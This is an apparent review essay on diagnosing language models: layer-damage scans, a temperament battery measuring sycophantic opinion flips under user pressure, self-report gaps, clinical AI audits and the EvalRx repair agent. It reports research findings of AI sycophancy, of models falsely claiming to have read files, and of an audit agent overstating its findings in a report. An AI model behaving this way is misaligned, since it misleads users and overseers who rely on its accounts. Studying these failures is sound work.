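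The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the scan and the damage test are so similar. Both corrupt a component and record how much the output changes. The activation scan is a more independent predictor, and for Qwen it pointed to the early MLPs rather than attention.

The weak points were almost unchanged after tuning, at −17.4 and −18.1, so ordinary instruction tuning can leave a weakness in place. Jeong concludes that no amount of training can remove the weak points, but one published tuned version per family is too little evidence for such a general claim.

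### Why damage to the first layer is so destructive

Researchers already knew that the first layer was important before Neural MRI was developed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer other than the first barely affected a model's predictions, and that older image-recognition networks behaved similarly. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tested eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy after most layer deletions and swaps, but removing the first layer was catastrophic.

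The middle layers are probably robust because each layer adds its output to a running total. If one is removed, the layers above it still receive what the others added. Lad and colleagues suspect that training uses this to spread the work over several parallel paths. They describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that converts words into numbers. Without the first layer, the rest of the model receives input unlike any it received in training.

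Part of this early work is joining word fragments. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into unusual pieces and fed them to Llama 2 7B. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. In successful cases, attention carries information from the earlier fragment to the last one, and an MLP combines the two. They scored how closely the result matched the model's representation of the unsplit word. Disabling the second layer's MLP lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.78, and disabling the first layer's had a similar effect. After the fourth layer, disabling an MLP made almost no difference.

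*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) adds that the first attention layer in GPT-2 favours words that are close together and related, which is necessary for joining fragments. These findings suggest why both blocks matter early on, but not why Llama depends on the MLP and Qwen on attention. That makes the contrast between the two models the most interesting observation in Jeong's case studies.

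A model's weak point can be a layer other than the first. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), removing the first layer from the tiny model SmolLM2-135M did no harm, while removing layer 11 multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 600. The weak point can also depend on the task. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that early components of a Falcon model were generally the most important, but removing attention from the middle third of its layers reduced its score on school mathematics to zero. A test that covers only some layers and uses only a question about the capital of France could miss both weaknesses.

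Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader damage test in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They disabled parts of five models with about a billion parameters each, and used another model to check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Early layers again mattered most. Tuned models showed 81% fewer symptoms than base models. This fits the improvement in Llama, but the study included no base version of Gemma, so it cannot confirm or refute the deterioration in that model.

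The study also gives a reason for caution about applying medical labels to models. In a subset that human experts checked, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of 255 model texts did. The damaged models showed individual symptoms that doctors would recognize, but not the combinations that define the human conditions. Roll and colleagues add that disabling a component puts a model in a state that never occurred in training, so the result describes how the model behaves when disrupted, not what the component normally does.

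Larger models may be harder to examine. In a follow-up, Roll and colleagues damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and found no detectable symptoms. If most large models pass such a test, it cannot be used to distinguish them. Neural MRI handles models of up to about 8 billion parameters and needs access to their weights, so outsiders cannot use it on models that a provider offers only online.

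## The Model Temperament Index

The Model Temperament Index uses only a model's answers, without the access to weights that Neural MRI requires. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) uses this battery to profile ten small open models. Temperament here means a stable tendency in how a model behaves, as distinct from what it can do. Two models with the same exam score differ in temperament if one abandons its opinions under pressure and the other keeps them.

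The idea grew out of the withdrawn diagnosis of Mistral 7B, whose survival in a simulated game depended heavily on its persona. Jeong now regards such sensitivity as a trait. A companion paper, *M-CARE* (2026), covers how to document and classify disorders, and the index is meant to supply the missing baseline of normal variation. Ten small models, each tested in a single configuration, provide limited evidence for such a baseline.

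Because the index describes traits, Jeong treats both ends of every scale as legitimate. A model that reacts strongly to its surroundings adapts easily but may be inconsistent, and one that follows instructions faithfully may be easier to manipulate. This neutrality suits some behaviour better than others. A model can reasonably give a longer answer when a question is reworded, but if it gives a different answer to a question of fact, at least one answer is wrong. It is also hard to see when anyone would want a model whose performance collapses under stress, and Jeong gives no example.

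### Four axes and two stages

The battery has four axes, and each end of an axis has a letter:

- *Reactivity* is how much the output varies when the setting changes but the task does not. The tester rewords a question, moves it from a hospital to a boardroom, presents an outcome as a gain or a loss, or mentions an observer. The tester never tells the model to play a role, since obeying would be compliance. High scorers are Fluid (F) and low scorers Anchored (A).
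- *Compliance* is how far instructions and pressure from a user move a model away from its default behaviour. Models are Guided (G) or Independent (I).
- *Sociality* is how much attention a model gives to people's feelings and relationships without being asked. One test requests three ways to shorten a project by two weeks, with and without the remark that the team is exhausted and morale is low. Models are Connected (C) or Solitary (S).
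- *Resilience* is how well performance holds up under overload, contradictory information and false premises. The score is the quality of the answer under stress divided by its quality without stress. Models are Tough (T) or Brittle (B).

A dash in place of one of the first three letters means that the model falls in the middle.

The two-stage design separates ability from tendency. Suppose an instruction calls for exactly three sentences without adjectives. The tester first checks that the model can write such an answer, so that inability isn't mistaken for non-compliance. If it can, the tester then gives the instruction where it conflicts with the model's usual behaviour, and only this second stage counts towards the score. Jeong says that every axis works this way but describes the ability check only for compliance.

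The base version of Llama 3.1, before instruction tuning, never changed its opinion under pressure and got a perfect score for resisting false premises. Jeong attributes both results to a failure to engage with the user, but the model still gets the letter for Independent. Checking first whether it could hold an opinion in conversation might have kept it out of the pressure test.

### Five turns of pressure

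The main compliance test starts with a debatable question, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work. After the model takes a position, the user pushes back five times in a fixed order: polite disagreement, a confident counter-claim, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure, and a challenge to the model's competence.

After each turn, a program looks for phrases such as "I believe" to work out the model's current position. The flip rate is the share of scenarios in which that position reverses at least once. Jeong also reports the average turn of the first reversal. These averages are consistent with ten scenarios per model. Mistral's average of 2.57, for example, is 18 turns divided by seven flips. With seven flips in ten scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

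The method for detecting flips is questionable. Jeong's example of a flip is a model that first says remote work is more productive and later says that office work has advantages, but a person can believe both without contradiction.

The test also mixes pressure with evidence. In the first turn, the user says that most studies show the opposite, and in the third, that Harvard Business Review and McKinsey do too. A model that changes its answer may be giving in to the pressure or responding to the claimed evidence. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025), which Jeong adapted, avoids this problem in its debates. There, the user repeats the same statement of disagreement four times without offering any evidence.

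Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score a model's reaction to pressure separately from its reaction to new evidence. In their running example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the leader only says "I need you to take my side", the model should keep saying that intent is unproven. If the leader shows it a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view, and failing to do so counts as an error. A separate scale measures whether the model acknowledges the leader's frustration, which it can do kindly without agreeing.

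Under this standard, a model's readiness to revise an opinion about something like remote work is a trait that can reasonably vary, but abandoning a well-supported judgment because someone insists is a defect. Jeong's flip rate counts both kinds of change.

The fixed script is also milder than some newer tests. Pulipaka and colleagues have a language model play the user and adapt to each reply, and *SPINE* (2026) does this for up to 25 turns.

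### Results for ten models

Jeong ran about 193 tests on each model, using the default instructions and a temperature of zero. Programs did all the scoring, mostly by counting words and checking rules. In the table, the false-premise score is one of the three parts of resilience. The last column gives each model's code under the published cut-offs.

| Model | Reactivity | Flip rate | Sociality | Resilience | False premises | Printed code | Code from cut-offs |
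|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.158 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.97 | A-ST | A-ST |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.353 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.85 | FGST | FG-T |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | 0.385 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.90 | FICT | FICT |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.201 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.81 | AICT | -ICT |
| Gemma2 (9B) | 0.225 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.93 | AGCT | -GCT |
| Phi4-mini (3.8B) | 0.444 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.93 | FIST | FI-T |
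| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.407 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.97 | F-CT | F-CT |
| Gemma3 (4B) | 0.114 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 | A-CT | A-CT |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | 0.295 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.83 | FGST | -GST |
| Llama 3.1 base (8B) | 0.564 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 1.00 | FISB | FISB |

The most useful result is the contrast between Gemma2 and Qwen3. Gemma2 gave way in every opinion scenario but mostly resisted false premises. One false-premise test asks about the economic effects of South Korea moving its capital from Seoul to Sejong in 2020. Qwen3 never gave way on opinions but had the lowest false-premise score of the nine tuned models, though its score of 0.81 still indicates some resistance.

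Jeong concludes that a company should test for the two weaknesses separately. This is sensible even if the pattern holds for only a few models, because a good result on one test did not guarantee a good result on the other.

The comparison between the two versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that instruction tuning made the model less reactive, more resilient and more willing to change its opinion. Hong and colleagues found something similar in the same pair. When the model had taken its assigned side in the first turn of a debate, the base version kept to it in the second turn 94% of the time and the tuned version 45%. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 100% and 99%, so the effect does not hold for every model.

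### What the scores measure

The reactivity scores in the table equal the average change in answer length, so a model that gives the same advice at greater length scores as more reactive than one that gives the opposite advice in the same number of words. This matches neither of the paper's descriptions of the score. The methods section gives the model's own similarity ratings as the main measure, and the appendix describes an average of changes in keywords and in length. With the appendix's average, only the base model would count as Fluid, instead of six of the ten models.

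Sociality has a similar problem. The program counts words such as "team", "morale" and "stress" and compares how often they occur in the two answers. But the emotional version of the sample request already contains "team" and "morale", so a model can raise its score by repeating the request. The program also looks for unprompted social remarks, but its list includes "additionally" and "note that", which often introduce remarks that aren't social.

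### Codes that miss their cut-offs

A model is Fluid if its reactivity score is above 0.30 and Anchored if it is below 0.20. The cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.15 for sociality, and 0.60 and 0.30 for the flip rate. A model is Tough if its resilience is above 0.70.

Five of the ten printed codes don't follow these rules. Gemma2, Qwen3 and SmolLM2 have mid-range reactivity scores, and Mistral and Phi4-mini have mid-range sociality scores, but the codes show a letter for each of these scores instead of a dash. Qwen3's and SmolLM2's scores are within 0.005 of a cutoff, so rounding may explain their letters, but the other three scores are not close to one.

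These errors affect the paper's conclusions. Jeong counts eight different codes among the ten models, but the printed table has nine, and applying the cut-offs gives every model its own code. Jeong also cites the code shared by SmolLM2 and Mistral as evidence that temperament does not depend on size, but under the cut-offs their codes differ.

Jeong set the cut-offs where the scores of the same ten models seemed to cluster, but acknowledges that this is circular and calls them provisional. Someone who tests an eleventh model can compare its scores with those of the first ten, but has little reason to think that crossing 0.30 means anything.

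### Are the four axes independent?

Among the nine tuned models, no two axes correlated more strongly than 0.41 in either direction. Jeong calls this strong evidence of construct validity, meaning that the tests measure the properties they are named after. But with nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The strongest observed correlation, −0.41 between reactivity and resilience, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.84 to 0.35. The data are therefore compatible with independent axes, but also with two axes that largely measure the same thing.

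The resilience scores add to the problem because they cluster near the top of the scale. Eight of the nine models scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75. Without DeepSeek-R1, the correlation shrinks from −0.41 to about −0.17, so most of it came from one model.

The same limits apply within the axes. Jeong describes obedience to formatting rules and yielding on opinions as "fully independent" because their correlation was 0.002, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.67. Jeong notes that the formatting scores covered a narrow range, which pushes a correlation towards zero.

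There is probably a coding error as well. The published correlation between reactivity and compliance is 0.37, but the flip rates in the table give −0.37, and the other two correlations with compliance also have reversed signs. Jeong may have entered the share of scenarios without a flip. The error would mislead a reader about which traits go together, but it doesn't affect the argument about independence.

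The claim that temperament is independent of size is based on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Over a wider range, Hong and colleagues found that larger models held out longer in debates. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave way after an average of 0.83 turns, the 14-billion version after 3.65 and the 72-billion version after 4.90. The researchers told the models to defend a position, so part of the gain may come from better instruction-following, but the results still indicate that resistance to pressure can depend on capability.

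Jeong also compares the profiles with how four of the models had behaved in games. Mistral's profile supposedly matches its 100% rate of cooperation in a trust game. EXAONE also cooperated 100% of the time, although its letters for compliance and sociality are the opposite of Mistral's. Jeong describes these matches as after-the-fact stories, not predictions.

### Coherence and the Mindprint

Jeong originally considered a fifth axis, coherence, meaning the internal consistency of a model's outputs, but dropped it on the grounds that larger models are more coherent and the axis would therefore measure capability. The paper cites no evidence that larger models are more coherent, and some results suggest otherwise. In the Princeton tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Hariprasad's most consistent model was also the least accurate of those trained to follow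 instructions. Excluding traits that vary with size or capability could also rule out axes that Jeong kept. Larger models resisted pressure better in the debates, and Jeong concedes that coping with overload may partly reflect capability.

A stronger reason to keep coherence is that temperament is supposed to be stable. Before calling a behaviour a trait, a tester needs to show that the model behaves the same way on a second, equivalent set of questions. Jeong reports no such retest. Running the model at temperature zero does not replace one, because it only makes the model likely to give the same answer to the same question.

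Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, include consistency among the eight dimensions of a proposed profile called a Mindprint:

- *Calibration* of the model's stated confidence.
- *Source integrity:* whether it separates what it read from what it inferred or invented.
- *Suggestibility resistance:* whether it stays truthful under pressure and misleading framing.
- *Context stability:* whether it keeps to its facts, commitments and account of its own abilities.
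- *Expressive alignment:* whether its emotional tone suits the situation without misleading the user about what it is.
- *Tool integrity:* whether it chooses suitable tools and reports their results faithfully.
- *Drift monitoring:* whether the other dimensions change after an update.
- *Distributional grounding:* whether the statistical pattern of its words resembles that of text based on real sources.

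They consider context stability essential because people can work around a limitation that a system reports reliably, but not one that it describes differently each time. For example, a user who is correctly told that a model can't open a file will paste in the text. If the model sometimes falsely claims to have read the file, the user can't tell when pasting is necessary.

Most of these dimensions have a good end and a bad end, so the Mindprint describes defects more than traits. How much each defect matters depends on the use. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest that the same agent could be acceptable for brainstorming but not for unsupervised medical triage. They also want every profile to state confidence intervals, which Jeong's profiles lack, along with the model version, tools, date and conditions under which it holds.

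The Mindprint is still a design. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin have not profiled any model, and they describe developing the first protocols as the immediate task. They have therefore not shown that the eight dimensions are distinct, and some appear to overlap. For example, they discuss stability under rewording as part of suggestibility, but their glossary lists it under context stability. The Temperament Index does have results that others can check, although they are weak.

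### Asking a model about itself

Both proposals give more weight to a model's behaviour than to its self-description. Running 193 tests takes much more work than giving a personality questionnaire, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if models describe themselves poorly, as most of the evidence suggests they do.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models standard human questionnaires, then tasks that tested risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth). Only about 24% of the links between traits and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction seen in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed its sycophancy.

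The questionnaires may have been at fault, since they describe human personalities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very stable and formed five clear groups. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same five qualities.

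The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Because the human ratings were imperfect, the highest correlation possible was between 0.55 and 0.78, which is still far above 0.09. Self-reports can therefore pass every internal reliability check and still be nearly useless for comparing models.

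In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as a card game that involves risk, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. They repeated this with each model under about 54 combinations of settings and instructions. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as strongly as in people. General personality scores predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

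This link was much weaker when the questions and the task came in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed, so the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link.

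Two measures in Jeong's index break the index's own rule. For one reactivity measure, the model rates the similarity of its own answers from 1 to 7, and for one sociality measure, it rates how much it invested in the relationship. Jeong defends the similarity ratings by noting that they correlate at 0.971 with a separate measure of behaviour, and they do not appear to enter the published reactivity scores. Jeong reports no comparable check for the sociality rating.

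Replacing self-ratings with an LLM judge would not necessarily solve the problem. For the quality Contreras calls responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked.

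## The medical algorithmic audit and EvalRx, which trace failures to causes

The Temperament Index and the Mindprint describe how a model tends to behave. A hospital with a failing model also needs to know what its failures have in common, what causes them and how to prevent them. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for finding out in *The medical algorithmic audit*, which they adapted from a method for auditing AI inside companies. People do the work, in five stages:

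- *Scoping.* The auditors state what the system is for and what it should improve, such as the time a patient waits for surgery.
- *Mapping.* They list what could go wrong, both in the system and in the care around it.
- *Artifact collection.* They gather test data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model.
- *Testing.* They look for patterns in the errors.
- *Reflection.* They decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model or change its settings. Hospitals usually can't, but they can add human checks, restrict the system to certain patients or stop using it.

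The mapping stage uses failure modes and effects analysis, a procedure borrowed from safety engineering. The auditors rank risks by a risk priority number, which combines how severe a failure would be, how often it would occur and how likely someone is to notice it in time. In an audit of a hip-fracture detector, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors left out the likelihood of noticing a failure because most failures would be hard for staff to notice, so nearly all would have had the same score.

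These scores are subjective and only help auditors decide what to examine first. Liu, Glocker and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

In the testing stage, the auditors read the wrong answers and look for features the cases have in common. They also compare error rates between groups of cases. Some groupings are standard, such as age and sex. Experts choose others in advance because they matter for the task, and the review of errors may suggest more. Finally, they alter inputs to provoke failures, as AI-MASLD does.

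One such comparison tested a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the model had partly learned to recognise the treatment and did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### The hip-fracture detector

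*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports the hip-fracture audit. The audited model detects hip fractures in X-rays of emergency patients and was trained on 45,786 images from a hospital in Adelaide, Australia. On 400 new images from the same hospital, half of which showed fractures, it had a ranking score of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

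The model made only ten errors, of which nine were missed fractures and one was a false alarm. A radiologist reviewed the errors and noticed that several of the patients had abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The team then searched all 400 images for such cases and found six. The model was wrong on three of them, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

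With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The 50% error rate is also probably too high, because it includes the errors that drew attention to the group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible weaknesses, and that statistical proof is a separate task. That is reasonable as long as somebody then tests those weaknesses in more patients.

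The audit also found a pattern but did not establish its cause. Abnormal bones may have been too rare in the training images, or they may look like fractures to the model. The auditors recommended further monitoring and, if the weakness proved real, not using the model for these patients. A hospital can follow this advice without knowing the cause, but a developer needs to know it to repair the model.

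The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily have seen. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model suggested that it relied on a curve along the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. Displaced bone could form a similar curve by chance, but the team did not draw a conclusion from one image.

A larger problem appeared in a separate test on 81 images from Stanford, California. The ranking score was still 0.980, but the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, so its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The ranking score did not reflect the missed fractures because it only measures whether fractures score higher than healthy hips. The model also needs a cut-off to give a yes-or-no answer, and the team had set it at 0.62. Many Stanford fractures scored higher than the healthy hips but below 0.62.

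Lowering the cut-off to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4% and reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. This shows the cut-off was wrong for Stanford, but it doesn't explain why the scores had shifted. The team chose the new value after seeing the results, so another hospital would need its own data to set a cut-off.

### EvalRx

Software agents can now do much of an auditor's work. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which asks where a medical image model will be used. The agent then simulates likely changes, such as different lighting, and reports the weaknesses it finds. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents.

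The agent's explanations still need checking. When it changed the brightness of skin images, the share of melanomas that one model detected fell from 59% to 47%. The agent wrote in its report that the model would miss every third melanoma, but at a 47% detection rate the model misses more than half.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the medical audit, extended the idea to general-purpose models in *EvalRx*. They call the result a "model health check". One of their cases is Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model from Nvidia that got only 12.0% of answers right when asked to put lists of words in order. EvalRx works in five steps:

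1. *Probe.* Agents run the model on questions with known answers and mark each answer right or wrong. For each question they also record diagnostic signals, such as whether the answer changes when the question is reworded or how uncertain the model is about its next word. The result is a table with a row for each question and a column for each signal. If no existing tool measures a suspected weakness, an agent writes one.
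2. *Explore.* The agents look for signals that go with wrong answers. With 44 measurements, as in the Nemotron case, about two would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck even if none meant anything. EvalRx therefore applies a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the signals that pass.
3. *Diagnose.* The agents write one to three hypotheses about the cause. Each must name the affected questions, the test, the expected direction of the result and the smallest effect that would count. The agents cannot change these afterwards.
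4. *Verify.* The system runs the tests and labels each hypothesis supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. *Repair.* The agents try the least invasive repair first. They can change the prompt, then add tools or extra steps around the model, then adjust its activations while it runs. Retraining comes last and needs human approval. They choose the best candidate on the questions they have already studied, then compare it with the unchanged model on new ones.

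For Nemotron, seven signals remained after the correction. The strongest was sensitivity to rewording, an inconsistency that other batteries report as a result but that served here as a clue to the cause of failures. The tests supported three hypotheses, including that the model got stuck repeating itself. The repair, a prompt telling the model to copy the words strictly, raised accuracy on the new questions to 25.6%. The model still failed on about three quarters of them, so either the diagnosis explains only some of its failures or the prompt only partly corrects them.

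The table compares this case with two others, both involving Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model. All accuracy figures come from the new questions.

| Task | Status of the diagnosis | Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Three hypotheses supported | Prompt requiring strict copying | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 |
| Questions about charts | Two supported | Transcribe the chart, then zoom in to refine | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 |
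| Questions about sounds | One refuted, two inconclusive | Check the answer before committing to it | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 |

These gains are unlikely to be luck. If a repair had no effect, it should break about as many answers as it fixes, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 would occur less than once in 600 tries.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 ran EvalRx on models from the Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families, using four text, three visual and two audio tasks. Accuracy rose in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and task, by an average of 4.7 percentage points on text and 7.6 on images. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran EvalRx on the text tasks instead, 12 of 16 combinations improved, compared with 14 for Claude, and the average gain was similar.

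The models were all small or inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. Within the Gemma 4 family, however, the gains did not shrink with size, averaging 7.9 points for the smallest of three versions, 16.5 for the middle one and 14.1 for the largest.

The evidence for EvalRx's repairs is stronger than for its diagnoses, because it tested each repair on new questions but tested each hypothesis on the same questions that had suggested it. Fixing the test in advance stops an agent from adjusting it to get the desired answer, but a hypothesis based on a coincidence in those questions can still pass. The team reused the questions because a separate set would have contained too few failures of each kind, and pilot runs with a separate set had confirmed few hypotheses.

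### What a successful repair proves

A repair to a model supports a diagnosis only if it targets the suspected cause and works better than a comparable repair aimed at something else. Without that comparison, the repair could be like paracetamol, which lowers a fever whatever the infection, so a patient's improvement after taking it doesn't show which disease they have.

EvalRx lacks this comparison because it tested each repair only against the unchanged model. This omission matters in the sound case, where accuracy rose by 17 points although the tests had not confirmed any of the suspected causes. The repair had the model check its answer before committing to it, which could help with many different faults. The chart repair also gave the model extra steps, and any extra steps might have produced some of its gain. EvalRx reports the sound case as a repair without a confirmed mechanism, and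 leaves for future work a comparison between repairs guided by a diagnosis and repairs found by direct search with the same budget.

Kuhn and Buettner came closer to a proper control. They retrained four types of image model on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images. Some copies were trained on images altered to target likely weaknesses that ModelAuditor had identified, such as sensitivity to differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Others were trained with generic alterations from AutoAugment, or with none. All had the same training schedule, so extra training cannot explain the differences in performance. The targeted alterations improved performance on images from other hospitals more than the generic ones did. On skin images from an Australian clinic, models trained with the generic alterations performed worse than those trained with none.

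However, the generic set was designed for everyday photographs, so it may have been a poor fit for medical images. A stricter control would use alterations that ModelAuditor recommended for a different medical task.

*AskALCF* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from supercomputer users. Its diagnostic tool attributed some poor answers to a gap in the system's knowledge. When the researchers gave the system a page with the relevant information, its score for using the right facts rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same size as a control, the score was 0.060, so adding text alone did not help.

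The same researchers changed a prompt to stop the assistant from asking follow-up questions when it already had enough information. This time, behaviour also changed on questions that the instruction should not have affected. They concluded that they would need a placebo prompt to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of changing the prompt at all.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) reports a related experiment on whether a correct diagnosis helps with repair. Five coding agents tried to fix 300 faults in ordinary software, and all five fixed significantly more when they were told what had caused the fault. When they were given the cause of a different fault instead, they did about as well as with no diagnosis. This is good evidence that the content of a diagnosis matters, at least for software bugs, whose causes are easier to trace than those of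 a language model's errors.

Even a repair that beats a placebo may not identify a single cause. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied failures in teams of AI agents. Their system guesses which step went wrong, edits the instructions or the plan at that point, and reruns the rest of the task. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at web and research tasks into successes. But several edits could each rescue the same task, so a successful edit shows that changing that step was enough, though changing other steps may have worked equally well.

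The same problem affects tests that use human diagnoses as the answer key. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 failures in which people had marked the step responsible, and found the label uncertain in 14. In most of those 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so the uncertain labels partly explain its low overall score.

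In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found a sharper mismatch between diagnosis and repair inside a model. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an older open model, had learned. To locate each fact, they corrupted the words naming its subject and then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, much as Jeong did with France and Poland. They then edited the weights of one layer to change the model's answer.

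Edits to layer 6 almost always worked, even for facts that the first test had located elsewhere. At that layer, the correlation between the strength of the diagnosis and the success of the edit was −0.13. After accounting for which layer was edited, the diagnosis explained only another 0.1% of the variation in success. Someone who edited only the layer the diagnosis identified would have seen the edit work and wrongly taken this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

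A diagnosis should also be repeatable. *ReplayRCA* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to find the step responsible for each of 62 agent failures. Two runs with the same prompt chose the same step 74% of the time. If a failure could be repaired at more than one step, both answers could be useful, but a report that names only one gives a false impression of certainty.

### Monitoring shared capabilities in hospitals

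An audit examines one system, but a hospital may run dozens of tools on the same language model. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose grouping tools by the capability they rely on and monitoring each group as a whole. They list eight capabilities, including summarising, translating and extracting information from records.

Their example is an imaginary hospital with three summarising tools. One summarises hospital stays, one writes notes from recorded appointments and one prepares instructions for patients going home. Each occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of these omissions, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, so it can fix all three tools by shortening their input.

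Combining the reports makes it easier to tell a real pattern from chance. Suppose each of the three tools leaves something out of 2 in 100 short records and 6 in 100 long ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time for a single tool, but only about 1% of the time for the three together, with 6 omissions in 300 short records and 18 in 300 long ones.

This works only if the tools share the fault. If one tool has a badly written prompt, combining its results with those of two tools that work well makes the problem harder to see. Kellogg and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to check that a failure comes from the model and not from the software around it, and to confirm it on stored examples from every tool. They would also keep monitoring very high-risk uses separately. Kelly and colleagues found that failures clustered only slightly even among close variants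 of the same simple task, so tools that share only a broad capability such as summarising may have fewer weaknesses in common than the proposal assumes.

The proposal includes no trial, and no hospital appears to have published one since. The health system of the University of California, San Francisco, has tested a more conventional approach. Its *Overview of Approach* describes a quick, consensus-based process that staff developed for choosing what to monitor, with priorities such as safety, fairness and effects on work. They piloted it on one tool, an AI scribe that drafts doctors' notes. A trial of capability-based monitoring would need several tools that share a model, and would have to count the faults that the combined reports revealed and separate monitoring missed.

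## Tests that detect unannounced changes in a served model

An audit or a repair applies only to the model that the tester examined, and most users cannot check whether they are still using that model. They send requests to an endpoint, the online address through which a provider serves a model, and get only text back. The provider can retrain the model, store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or replace the software and chips that run it, all without changing the model's name. Even an improvement can break software that depends on the old behaviour.

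### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to changes in served models by comparing OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Developers could choose between the dated versions, so the study did not detect an unannounced change, but it showed how much one update could change a model's behavior.

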